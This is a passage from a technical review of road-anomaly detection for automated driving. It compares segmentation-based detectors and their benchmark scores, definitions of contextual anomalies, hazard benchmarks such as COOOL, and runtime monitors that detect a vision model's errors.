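- A filter removes alarms from regions of "stuff", meaning shapeless things such as sky, vegetation and buildings. It spares the road, where unknown objects often lie.

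Together these raised average precision to 69% and cut FPR95 to 9.5%, compared with 24% without the filter. Accuracy on the ordinary classes was 1.5 points higher than plain Mask2Former's, so training with outside examples doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the filter relies on the network's labels. It deletes any alarm on an object that the network confidently labels as a building, which is the label it gave the overturned bus in SDAC.

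RbA, short for "rejected by all" and also from 2023, uses the same totals differently:

score = −Σₖ tanh(qₖ)

The function tanh levels off at 1, so no single class can dominate the sum. For example, an ordinary road pixel with a total of 0.98 for road and almost nothing for the other classes scores about −0.75. A sofa pixel with totals of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 scores about −0.12, which is higher and so more anomalous. Softmax probabilities must add up to 100% across the known classes, but these totals can all be close to zero, so the network can leave a pixel unassigned. This works fairly well even without outside examples. On RoadAnomaly, the 60-image predecessor of RoadAnomaly21, RbA had an average precision of 78% without them and 85% with them.

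These methods depend on Mask2Former's design. Several of the best use a version whose image encoder has about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

Classifying regions did not fully remove the patchiness either. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Objectomaly* that Mask2Anomaly still blurred the boundaries between neighbouring objects, gave uneven scores within one object and raised false alarms on shadows and textured backgrounds. Their method adds the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without naming them. The method then replaces the scores inside each outline with their average and cleans up the edges. With no further training, this raised average precision on RoadObstacle21 from 93% to 97% and lowered FPR95 from 0.15% to 0.07%.

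### Adding language

Recent methods use CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its representation of "vegetation" covers much more variety than one learned from Cityscapes, which should help detectors recognize unusual-looking trees and skies.

He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, build on Mask2Anomaly. Their method, VL-Anomaly, works as follows:

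1. For each of the 19 classes, it forms a text prompt from 16 adjustable vectors and the class name, and CLIP turns the prompt into an embedding.
2. In training, an added module learns to bring the features of each pixel and each mask close to the embedding of the correct class and away from the other 18.
3. At run time it computes three numbers for each class k: the segmentation network's confidence, the similarity between the pixel's features and the class text, and the similarity between the whole image and the class text.
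4. It combines them into one score:

S = 1 − maxₖ (0.7 · confidenceₖ + 0.2 · pixel similarityₖ + 0.1 · image similarityₖ)

If the best class for a sofa pixel is "car", with values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.69. He and colleagues set the weights by hand after looking at several datasets, a limitation they acknowledge. The additions slow the system from 8.3 to 6.7 images per second on a desktop graphics card.

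Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP without retraining anything. They start with a soft anomaly map from Maskomaly, an earlier method that reads Mask2Former's masks, and then check the road:

1. One of Mask2Former's 100 queries, the 20th in their copy of the network, consistently covers the road. The method traces the outline of that region and fills it in.
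2. Any gap, meaning an area inside the outline that the road mask does not cover, is a candidate anomaly.
3. The method cuts out each gap as a small picture, and CLIP compares it with 19 descriptions such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If CLIP's confidence in one of these exceeds 0.8, the method treats the object as known. Otherwise it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

This suits small objects surrounded by asphalt. An object at the kerb may leave no gap, if the road outline simply bends around it.

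Both methods measure distance from the known classes. VL-Anomaly takes the maximum over the 19 class names, so a pixel that closely matches any of them gets a low score. The stated aim of He and colleagues is to suppress false alarms, not to recognise new categories. The road method checks whether a gap in the road resembles one of the same 19 names. A stop sign printed on a billboard matches "traffic sign" in both methods, and neither checks what the sign is attached to.

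Yan and Elger tried some broader prompts, including "something unusual in a driving scene". CLIP receives only the cut-out gap, with most of the scene removed, so it has little context for judging what is unusual. The prompts work as extra alternatives to the 19 known labels. They raised average precision on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 67% to 75% and made almost no difference on the other datasets.

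### Current scores

Each cell below gives average precision and then FPR95, both in percent. The last two rows are older results, included as history.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectomaly (2025) | 96.6 / 0.6 | not reported | not reported |
| VL-Anomaly (2026) | 95.1 / 3.5 | 69.5 / 8.4 | 90.7 / 2.3 |
| Road outline with CLIP (2026) | 92.8 / 2.9 | 67.4 / 11.2 | 65.4 / 31.6 |
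| The same with "unusual" prompts (2026) | 92.9 / 2.9 | 75.0 / 11.2 | 65.4 / 31.6 |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | 88.7 / 14.6 | 46.0 / 4.4 | 95.2 / 0.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability (2017) | 28.0 / 72.0 | 1.8 / 44.9 | 12.9 / 39.8 |

Detectors have improved since 2017, but the differences among the newest methods are less certain. The 2026 papers used the validation images, and RoadAnomaly21 has only ten of those, so one poorly detected object could change the result by several points.

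VL-Anomaly's apparent gain in average precision on Lost and Found, from 46.0% to 69.5%, probably isn't a real improvement. Rai and colleagues also reported Mask2Anomaly's result on the validation images, and its average precision there was 69.4%, with an FPR95 of 9.5%, which nearly matches VL-Anomaly. The baseline is similarly uncertain on RoadAnomaly21. Mask2Anomaly's published average precision is 88.7%, with an FPR95 of 14.6%, but Song and colleagues got 95.9% and 2.4% when they ran it without its filter as the starting point for Objectomaly. Their additions raised average precision by less than one point, although they cut FPR95 to 0.6%. On this evidence, it is hard to say that language has improved detection much.

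RoadAnomaly21 is also close to saturated. UNO, a Mask2Former-based method from 2024, already reached 96.3%. Lost and Found leaves more room for improvement because its objects are small. The best FPR95 among the 2026 methods is 8.4%, or roughly 170,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image.

### False alarms and missed objects

False alarms cluster in the background. He and colleagues show older detectors reacting to clouds, unusual colours and the texture of trees, all of which belong to known classes. Chan and colleagues measured how many more objects are missed when the threshold is raised to remove false alarms, using entropy maximisation on Lost and Found with entropy scaled from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false patches from 8,068 to 135 but increased missed objects from 191 to 879. They then added a small classifier that judges each flagged patch by its shape, position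 and uncertainty. At the 0.3 threshold, this cut false patches to 290 while missed objects rose to 308, a much better trade-off than raising the threshold.

Component-level scores show missed objects more clearly. On RoadAnomaly21, VL-Anomaly has an average precision of 95% but a component-level F1 score of 48.7%, about the same as Mask2Anomaly's 48.6%. Objectomaly scores 60.8%, mainly because about 95% of the area it flags belongs to real anomalies. Its patches overlap the true objects less than Mask2Anomaly's do (44% against 55%), so it gained precision partly by covering less of the objects.

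Refinement with SAM can't recover an object that the first detector missed entirely, since there is no score to spread over the outline. A related method called LR, which uses SAM's own features, shows how badly missed objects can hurt performance at high recall. Shoeb and colleagues list it with an average precision of 84% on Lost and Found, second among 16 methods, but an FPR95 of 100%. This means that a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels also flags every normal pixel. They note that SAM produces no mask for an object unless it is prompted at that location, which would explain the result.

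Benchmark rules can hide errors on small objects too. The two road-obstacle benchmarks that Shoeb and colleagues review discard predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels before counting components. This removes noise that would otherwise count as false alarms, but also correct detections of small or distant debris.

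## Anomalies defined by context: familiar objects in an unusual relation

A detector that looks for objects outside the label set has no basis for flagging traffic lights on a truck, because "traffic light" and "truck" are both in the set. The anomaly is their combination. Data analysts and psychologists described this kind of anomaly long before driving researchers studied it.

### Context in data analysis

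Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey covering fields from card fraud to medicine, distinguish three types of anomaly:

- A point anomaly is a single item that is unusual compared with all the others, such as a card payment far above anything the customer normally spends.
- A contextual anomaly is unusual in one context but would be normal in another. A temperature of 35°F (about 2°C) can be normal in winter and anomalous in summer at the same place.
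- A collective anomaly is a group of related items that is unusual as a group. One low reading in a heart trace means little, but a low reading that lasts too long can be a sign of a disorder.

For contextual anomalies, "Anomaly Detection: A Survey" divides the data into contextual attributes, such as the month, and behavioural attributes, such as the temperature. Suppose a customer spends $100 a week, except at Christmas, when the bill reaches $1,000. A $1,000 purchase in July is a contextual anomaly. The customer spends that amount every Christmas, but its probability given the month is very low.

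The truck fits this scheme if the behavioural attribute is "a traffic light is present" and the contextual attribute is whatever the light is attached to. Chandola and colleagues stress that the context must be specified as part of the problem, and that this is sometimes hard. A street image has no equivalent of the month column in a table of temperatures, so someone has to choose the relevant context, which could be the pole, the truck, the lane or the time of day.

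### Five relations between an object and its setting

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed that five relations might be enough to tell a coherent scene from a collection of unrelated objects, and illustrated each with a fire hydrant.

| Relation | How a hydrant could violate it |
|---|---|
| Support | It floats in the air |
| Interposition | The building behind it shows through it |
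| Probability | It stands in a kitchen |
| Position | It sits on top of a mailbox in a street |
| Size | It is larger than a building |

A viewer can largely check the physical relations, Support and Interposition, without knowing what the object is. The psychologists acknowledge that identity sometimes matters, since birds and balloons can float. The other three relations depend on the object's identity.

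The difference between Probability and Position matters most for driving. A list of the objects present is enough to identify a hydrant in a kitchen as odd, but not a hydrant on a mailbox, because "hydrant, mailbox, street" also describes a normal street. Similarly, "truck, traffic light, road" describes almost any busy junction, so the list can't reveal that those objects are oddly placed.

The psychologists also tested whether people notice such relations early or only after identifying all the objects. They showed 96 students 247 drawn scenes for 150 milliseconds each, too briefly for a second glance. Each student read the name of an object, saw the scene, and then said whether that object had been at a marked spot. Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that violated at least one relation. Position violations impaired detection at least as much as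 Probability violations, so the students seem to have taken in the detailed arrangement along with the objects' identities. Conventional driving software, by contrast, labels the objects first.

The five relations don't cover every anomaly on a road. A stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard is well supported, belongs in a street and is about where stop signs usually stand. It may be too large, but it is unusual mainly because it is a picture, which none of the five relations covers.

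### Corner-case levels for driving

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) use the terms single-point, contextual and collective anomaly for road scenes. They sort corner cases, meaning unexpected situations on the road, into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windshield, glare from a low sun |
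| Domain | Heavy snow, traffic that drives on the left |
| Object: single-point anomaly | A bear in a residential street, people crossing with a wheeled walker and crutches |
| Scene: contextual anomaly | A tree across a street after a storm, traffic cones around an oil spill that is no longer visible, a car parked on the sidewalk |
| Scene: collective anomaly | A demonstration, a rush-hour traffic jam, a construction site with many extra signs |
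| Scenario | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer, a car changing lanes without signalling |

The object level roughly matches label-membership anomalies, and the domain level matches covariate shift. Contextual anomalies are "known objects in unusual locations", so the cones are a contextual anomaly only for a network that has learned cones. In ISSU, where cones are outside the label set, they would belong at the object level. Adding a class can therefore turn a label-membership anomaly into a contextual one instead of removing it.

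Location is also only one kind of relation. It covers the lights on the truck, but not the stop sign on the billboard, since a roadside is a normal place for a stop sign.

### Unusual combinations of ordinary observations

Elhafsi and colleagues (2023) defined semantic anomalies more broadly, as inputs that are out of distribution for the system as a whole because they combine individually in-distribution observations in an unusual, "tricky" way.

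They support it with a thought experiment about a perception model with perfect uncertainty estimates, meaning it is never over- or underconfident. Such a model could still detect the stop sign on the billboard without treating it as out of distribution, because it has learned well what stop signs look like. Better confidence scores, the goal of much work on class-based detectors, would therefore not solve this problem.

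The word "tricky" is informal, but the definition needs something like it. Any street scene, described in enough detail (this red van, behind that cyclist, beside a woman with two dogs), is probably a combination that has never occurred before, so almost every scene would be anomalous if novelty were enough. "Tricky" limits the definition to combinations that could mislead the system, which makes the anomaly depend on the system. For example, a car that took the positions of stop signs only from a map would have no trouble with the billboard.

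### A rule for pairs of objects

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, put the idea into a formula as part of SAVANT, a method for finding such scenes with vision-language models. Let O be the set of objects in the image, R(oᵢ, oⱼ) the relation between two of them, and C the expected context. Then

A(image) = 1 if some pair (oᵢ, oⱼ) in O has R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C, and 0 otherwise.

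For the truck, the rule works like this:

1. The objects are a traffic light, a truck and a road.
2. The truck is driving on the road, which is in C.
3. The traffic light is carried on the truck, which is not in C.
4. One unexpected pair is enough, so A = 1.

Besides the truck, Brusnicki and colleagues show three other anomalies: the billboard, a moon that looks like a traffic light, and police cars crossing a road diagonally. The rule is harder to apply to the last two.

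If the system recognises the moon, the relevant pair is "moon in sky", which is fully expected, so A = 0. The rule gives an alarm only if the system mistakes the moon for a traffic light and then detects that this light hangs in the sky with no pole. That could be a useful check on the perception software, but the alarm would come from a wrong label on a familiar object, since the scene itself contains no unusual relation.

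In the police car scene, "police car on road" and "police car near police car" are both normal. The rule can flag the scene if R also records each car's angle to the lane markings, but any car changing lanes or turning is also at an angle. The police cars differ in that several are at an angle together, or stay that way, which a single pair in a single image can't show.

One of the test videos that Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) generated for *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* shows a stop sign on a T-shirt. Whether a system flags this scene as anomalous depends on how finely it describes relations. "Stop sign printed on shirt" is presumably outside C, but a system that records only that a stop sign overlaps a person can't distinguish the T-shirt from a school crossing guard holding up a real sign, which drivers must obey.

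The result also depends on the label. If the system labels the object "picture of a stop sign", nothing is out of place, because shirts and billboards often carry pictures. Changing the list of classes can therefore remove contextual anomalies, a weakness they share with label-membership anomalies.

### When pairs are too few

Some anomalies cannot be found by checking pairs, however well the system describes them. Take a pedestrian who crosses against a red signal:

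- The pedestrian is on the crossing, as pedestrians are whenever the signal is green.
- The pedestrian faces a red signal, as people waiting at the kerb do.
- The signal controls the crossing, as it always does.

Each pair is normal, and only the three facts together make the scene anomalous. One could define a "crossing against" relation between the pedestrian and the signal, but that relation still implicitly involves the third object.

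Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) label triplets of an event, a scene and an attribute in *CUEBENCH*, a benchmark of 2,950 general videos. For example, they label "crossing road, zebra crossing, green light" as normal and "crossing road, road, pedestrian jaywalking" as an anomaly. They separate 18 kinds of event that are anomalous in any setting, such as vandalism, from 14 that depend on context, such as crossing a road or climbing. The context-dependent events produce 409 anomalous triplets and 194 normal ones, so the event alone gives little indication of whether anything is wrong.

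Other anomalies involve only two objects, but a single image doesn't show how they are related. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a driving dataset of mostly simulated clips, includes a child running away from a guardian and a dog leaving its owner. Children on a street are often some distance from adults, so the system has to determine which adult is responsible for the child and whether the gap between them is growing.

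### The expected set

The rule also needs C, which Brusnicki and colleagues describe as the spatial, relational and functional constraints on valid arrangements of objects, but they don't list these constraints. SAVANT instead asks a vision-language model whether the scene is anomalous, so the model's implicit standard for what is normal takes the place of C. That may be the only practical choice, but it means the formula describes the task without determining which scenes are anomalous.

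Writing C out by hand would be laborious. The 19 Cityscapes classes give 361 ordered pairs, each of which may allow many relations, and a vocabulary of 1,000 object names gives a million pairs. Omissions would also cause frequent false alarms, because a single unlisted relation flags the scene. A street with 30 objects has 435 pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of standing in a harmless but unlisted relation, about 35% of normal scenes would raise an alarm (1 − 0.999⁴³⁵).

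Adejumo and colleagues' catalogue of 112 scenarios gives each object a "nominal context", the place where it belongs and where reacting to it is correct. Brake lights, for instance, belong on the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and a fire hose belongs coiled on a fire engine. The catalogue is clear and easy to check, but it covers only situations that somebody has thought of.

### Rare, physically implausible and inappropriate

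What belongs in C depends on what "unusual" means, and the word has at least three meanings here. A relation can be rare, physically implausible (like the floating hydrant), or inappropriate, meaning that it breaks a rule or convention. The judgements in this table are informal, but they show how often a relation is unusual in one sense and not in another.

| Case | Rare? | Physically implausible? | Inappropriate? |
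|---|---|---|---|
| Car parked on the sidewalk | Not where parking is scarce | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian crossing against a red signal | No | No | Yes |
| Traffic lights carried on a truck | Yes | No | No |
| Tree fallen across a street | Yes | No | No, since nobody broke a rule |
| Car that seems to hang above the road but is a video advertisement | Fairly | Yes, if it were a real car | No |

If C contains whatever is common, the rule flags the truck and ignores the pedestrian. If C contains whatever traffic law permits, it flags the pedestrian and ignores the truck. If C contains whatever is physically possible, it flags neither.

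Brusnicki and colleagues say they are looking for "contextually inappropriate" arrangements, but their main example, traffic lights carried on a truck, doesn't easily fit that description. A truck is a proper way to deliver traffic lights. The lights are inappropriate only as instructions to drivers, which nobody intended them to be.

A camera pointed at a real street can't record a physically impossible arrangement of objects, so if the software reports one, it has probably misread something, such as a reflection, a picture or the moon. A report of a rare or inappropriate arrangement may be correct, because such arrangements do occur on real streets.

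In *CAVE* (2025), a dataset of oddities in everyday images, annotators rate how surprising an anomaly is separately from how urgently it calls for action. One level on the surprise scale is "uncommon but plausible", and annotators also write a realistic explanation of how the anomaly might have happened. A bowl of soup served with a fork and no spoon counts as an anomaly, though it's easy to explain and endangers nobody. Separate ratings seem sensible for roads too, since a car may need to brake hard for an everyday jaywalker but may not need to react to a very surprising load on a truck.

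### Two meanings of "semantic anomaly"

These differences are harder to see because researchers use the term "semantic anomaly" in different senses. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, use it mainly for new classes. They recommend withholding one class at a time from a standard image collection, training a classifier on the rest, and testing whether it flags the missing class. The anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan are also new classes, whereas Elhafsi, Brusnicki and their colleagues use the term for odd arrangements of familiar objects.

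Ahmed and Courville write that a bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but that the setting should make no difference to a system that recognises objects. If the kitchen made an object recognition model less sure of the bed, the model would be biased. By this standard, a class-based detector that gives the lights on the truck a low anomaly score is working correctly.

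Other papers mix the two senses. *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives bicycles, tanks, trucks and ships, all new classes, as semantic anomalies for a system trained on cars. It then describes contextual anomalies as "quite close" to the anomalies it aims to detect.

The confusion affects comparisons between methods. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) sorts detectors by the corner-case levels of Breitenstein and colleagues, listing entropy maximisation under single-point anomalies and standardised max logits under contextual anomalies. Yet both methods compute scores from a segmentation network's output, and developers tested both on images from Lost and Found. A box on the road can reasonably be called either an unknown object or an object in the wrong place. But a reader who looked up "contextual" in the survey's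 table could conclude that methods for cases like the truck already existed in 2021, when tests had mostly shown that these detectors could find debris.

SAVANT's test images come from CODA, the collection of rare objects, and some of the anomalies labelled in them concern lighting or fog. A high score on such a set therefore doesn't measure how well a method handles odd arrangements in particular.

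### Recognising objects without their usual neighbours

The definitions based on context assume that a system recognises each object and that only the arrangement is unusual. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether recognition itself suffers when objects appear in unusual combinations.

They measured how typical a pair of classes is by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

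NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / (−ln p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both classes. The value is 0 if the classes occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Suppose trucks appear in 5% of images, traffic lights in 4%, and both in 1%. By chance, both would appear in 0.2%, so NPMI is ln 5 / −ln 0.01, or about 0.35, and the pair is typical. The measure captures what Biederman calls Probability but not Position because it ignores where the objects are, so it would not help detect traffic lights on a truck as an anomaly.

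The team calculated NPMI for the 80 COCO classes using about 117,000 photographs. For each class, they compared how well models recognised it among the objects that most typically appear with it and among those that least typically do. Every model did worse when the surrounding objects were atypical.

| Model | Type | Drop in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Object detector | 9.5 |
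| Co-DINO, larger version | Object detector | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector that takes class names as text | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a simple classifier | Model trained on unlabelled images | 8.6 |
| CLIP | Image and text model | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Image and text model | 11.0 |

The scores use different metrics, so only models of the same type can be compared. A larger Co-DINO had a smaller drop, but more data did not help the image and text models. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned images, five times as many as CLIP, and had a larger drop.

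Photographs with unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons, for instance because the objects are smaller. Gairola and colleagues therefore also generated 5,523 artificial scenes, some with pairs that never occur together in COCO's training images. On an early version of this set, they asked people to list the objects they saw. People found 98.3% of the target objects when these appeared without other objects and 97.3% when they appeared in company never seen in COCO. A version of DINOv3 trained on COCO fell from 98.0% to 67.0%, so the objects were visible and the model was relying on their usual neighbours. (Biederman's students lost far more than one point, but they had only 150 milliseconds and faced several other kinds of violation.)

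The result is for everyday objects, not road scenes, but it weakens the assumption that each object in an odd scene is easy to recognise. The context that makes a scene anomalous may also prevent a system from recognising an object in it, and a monitor that relies on the system's list of detected objects would then miss the odd pair.

The team reduced the problem by pasting objects into training images, favouring unlikely combinations. This removed DINOv3's 22-point gap on the artificial scenes. An existing method that pastes objects without regard to context did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from the pasting. On real photographs, the gap shrank only from 5.5 points to 3.9.

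## Anomalies defined by risk and by the action required

Whether a scene is hazardous is separate from whether the system recognises the objects and whether their arrangement is usual, because a car need not react to everything strange and must react to much that is ordinary. These three properties give eight combinations, all of which can occur on a street. In this table, "recognised" means that the object fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and "usual" is judged only from what a single photograph would show.

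| Recognised? | Usual in context? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A car parked at the kerb |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A child stepping out from behind a parked car |
| Yes | No | No | Traffic lights carried on a truck |
| Yes | No | Yes | A tree fallen across the street |
| No | Yes | No | A litter bin on the verge |
| No | Yes | Yes | A deep pothole on a road that has many |
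| No | No | No | A sofa dumped on the verge |
| No | No | Yes | A charged fire hose across the lane |

A perfect detector of objects outside the label set would flag the objects in the last four rows, two of which are harmless, and would miss the child and the tree. A perfect detector of unusual arrangements would catch the tree and the hose but miss the child and the pothole. Together they would miss only one hazard, the child, but they would also raise alarms for the truck, the bin and the sofa.

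The row for the child also covers most of what drivers brake for. For *INSIGHT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one annotator marked the area most likely to become dangerous in each of 1,000 images from BDD100K. The paper's examples are a vehicle in the next lane trying to merge and a pedestrian suddenly stepping onto the road, and both involve familiar classes in familiar places. The annotator looked at each image for at most five seconds, and two other people checked 100 of the images. Because the annotator had to choose exactly one area per image, the labels show which part of a scene seemed riskiest, even where nothing was very risky.

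### Anything on the road ahead

Location is the simplest proxy for risk. In RoadObstacle21, the companion to RoadAnomaly21, a detector must mark everything on the road that a car can't drive over, whether or not its class is known. Chan and colleagues added it partly because the label-set definition leaves the status of borderline classes and void regions unclear. Annotators can ignore both problems if they only have to decide whether something is in the way. The dataset also reflects a practical need, since an automated car has to know that the road ahead is free of hazardous objects.

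The dataset has 327 images from Germany and Switzerland, some with snow or taken at night. The team photographed 222 of them and got the other 105 from an earlier dataset. Any object enclosed by drivable surface counts as an obstacle. Parts of the surface that look different from the rest of the road do not, so a detector that flags a stain raises a false alarm. Everything beyond the road is labeled void.

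The benchmark is narrower than its definition. Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that are all unknown objects too, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. As a result, no image tests whether a detector flags a known object lying in the road, which is the case that separates this definition from the label-set one. They also removed children and bicycles from Lost and Found, which has the same effect. This is fair to detectors that look for unseen objects, but it leaves open whether those detectors would flag a fallen cyclist.

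One of the tested methods, road inpainting, was built for this task. It erases patches of the road, fills them with plausible road surface and compares the result with the original photograph. At the loosest overlap requirement, it missed 79 of the 388 obstacles, while entropy maximisation missed 136. But it produced 580 false detections and had an average precision of 53%, while entropy maximisation produced 151 and had an average precision of 85%. Which method is better depends on how much worse a missed obstacle is than a false alarm, which average precision doesn't account for.

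Location is also only a rough guide to risk. A plastic bag in the lane may be harmless, while a child behind a parked car may be a hazard before she steps onto the road.

### Discarding alarms away from the road

The same idea can serve as a filter on an existing detector. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, show RbA raising alarms on roadside vegetation and distant buildings, which have no bearing on where the car can go. Their method is called SOTA, after the first words of the title (it doesn't stand for "state of the art" here), and works as follows:

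1. RbA gives every pixel an anomaly score, and its segmentation network gives every pixel a class.
2. SOTA builds a road mask, with 1 for pixels labelled "road" and 0 for the rest, and cleans up its shape.
3. It multiplies the scores by the mask. A tree with a score of 0.7 drops to 0, while a tyre that the network took for road keeps its 0.9.
4. An attention module combines the masked scores with the original ones, because a tall object on the road can cover pixels of the pavement or buildings behind it.
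5. The result prompts a partly retrained version of SAM, the outlining model, which draws the final mask.

In the second step, if the network labels a sofa in the lane "car", the road mask has a hole there and the multiplication erases the sofa's score. Zheng and colleagues intend the clean-up to fill such holes, which would work if it expanded the road region and then shrank it. Their formula uses the reverse order, which removes stray specks and can't fill holes. With the formula as given, the fourth step has to restore the score.

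On RoadAnomaly, SOTA raised RbA's average precision from 85.4% to 92.5% and cut FPR95 from 6.9% to 4.0%. Little of the gain in average precision came from the road mask. A version that prompted the retrained SAM with unmasked scores reached 92.3%, and adding the masked scores raised this to 92.4%. The mask helped more on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the same change raised average precision from 73.0% to 74.9%.

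These benchmarks are poorly suited to testing relevance. RoadAnomaly21 counts anomalies anywhere in the image, so a filter that correctly ignores a tent in a field scores lower. RoadObstacle21 doesn't score anything beyond the road, so the filter has no roadside alarms to remove, and SOTA's average precision there is practically the same as RbA's (98.26% against 98.24%). Neither benchmark would penalise the filter's most worrying error, discarding a deer on the verge that is about to run.

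### Hazards that a driver reacted to

Video can show the deer starting to move and a human driver's response. *COOOL* ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label"; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 dashcam videos. Despite the name, its hazards include ordinary cars and pedestrians as well as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. Undergraduates and high-school students, supervised by researchers, drew a box around each object of interest in every frame and recorded when the driver reacted. When the driver reacts, between 1 and 18 potential hazards are in view, usually three.

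Competitors received the videos and the boxes but none of the hazard labels. They had three tasks:

- Decide for each frame whether the driver has reacted yet. The score is the share of frames answered correctly.
- Pick out the hazardous objects. The score is the number of correct picks divided by the number of true hazards or the number of picks, whichever is larger. Naming three objects when only one is a hazard therefore earns at most a third.
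- Describe the hazard in words. A description counts if it contains the annotators' label for the object, and extra guesses lower the score in the same way.

The final score is the average of the three. The best of 32 teams scored 0.573. *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) came second with 0.518, and its separate results were uneven.

| Task | Organisers' baseline | Second-placed team |
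|---|---|---|
| Driver's reaction | 0.584 | 0.821 |
| Hazardous objects | 0.221 | 0.570 |
| Description | 0.009 | 0.162 |

Even the 0.821 is less impressive than it looks, since answering "already reacted" for every frame scores 0.688.

For the second task, the baseline picked the object nearest the centre of the image. Picek and colleagues ran each object through a general image classifier and treated it as a hazard unless it was classified as a pickup truck, bus, motorcycle, tank or cloud. The classifier often mistook small or badly lit vehicles for tanks and clouds. Filtering by class scored 0.535, compared with 0.355 for selecting every object, and also dropping objects that barely moved across the image raised the score to 0.570. This label-membership rule treats anything other than a normal vehicle as dangerous. It does well on COOOL because the videos feature many unusual hazards,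 but on an ordinary street it would flag every pedestrian and miss a car pulling out.

A hazard label also depends on someone's judgment of what matters. In one COOOL video, the car passes a freeway exit with a small piece of debris on the ramp. The debris is unusual but no threat to a driver who isn't taking the exit. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection*, Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues (2025) add written hazard descriptions to the same videos. They point out that a system loses marks for sensibly ignoring the debris. They also object to the original scoring of descriptions, which matches text against a hidden list of words. They instead use embeddings to compare the meanings of sentences. To show how hard the benchmark is, they note that the top 15 competition entries averaged only 0.386.

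Every COOOL video contains at least one hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system raises an alarm on an uneventful drive. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz et al., 2025) describes a second competition that includes clips without any incident. Its roughly 700 videos come from COOOL and two other dashcam collections, DADA and Nexar. A system has to estimate the time left until the incident, decide whether the clip shows a hazard, an accident or neither, name the type, count the parties involved and rate the severity of any crash. A language model then turns these answers into a short incident report. Competitors get feedback from automatic text metrics, and human judges rank the best reports for accuracy, clarity and usefulness. The paper predates the competition, so it reports no scores.

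The driver's reaction is useful evidence because it shows that a competent observer thought the situation called for action. But drivers sometimes brake late, brake for nothing or fail to notice a hazard.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor could also ignore the question of what is dangerous and watch for mistakes by the model it protects. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the real purpose of a runtime monitor, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a proxy for it. Let f be the model and Ω(x) the correct answer for input x. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

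D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

In out-of-model-scope detection, an ideal monitor accepts everything in D_f and rejects everything outside it. The scope is specific to one model, so retraining that model changes what the monitor should reject.

Their first argument is that "in distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened test photographs in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear at which step the images left the training distribution, but each of the classifier's answers can still be marked right or wrong.

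The second argument is that detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting the model's errors. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can reject correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs and miss errors on familiar ones. The first problem doesn't arise for new classes, because a model can't correctly label an object whose class is outside its label set.

Guérin and colleagues measured the gap by pairing each of three standard collections of small images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input: three sets of new classes, three changes of appearance and three deliberate attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the model's errors it caught. Even for new classes, median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases the perfect detector missed over 7% of the errors. It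 did worse on changes of appearance and on attacks. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs or on detecting errors.

The 7% would probably be much larger on a road. Suppose a model misclassifies 630 of 10,000 familiar images and all 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect detector of new classes would miss only the 630 errors on familiar images, or 6% of the total. With only 100 images of new classes, it would miss 630 of 730 errors, or 86%. Unknown objects are rare in ordinary driving, so the second mix is more realistic.

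Some of the same researchers have since brought the two approaches together. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe three kinds of monitor:

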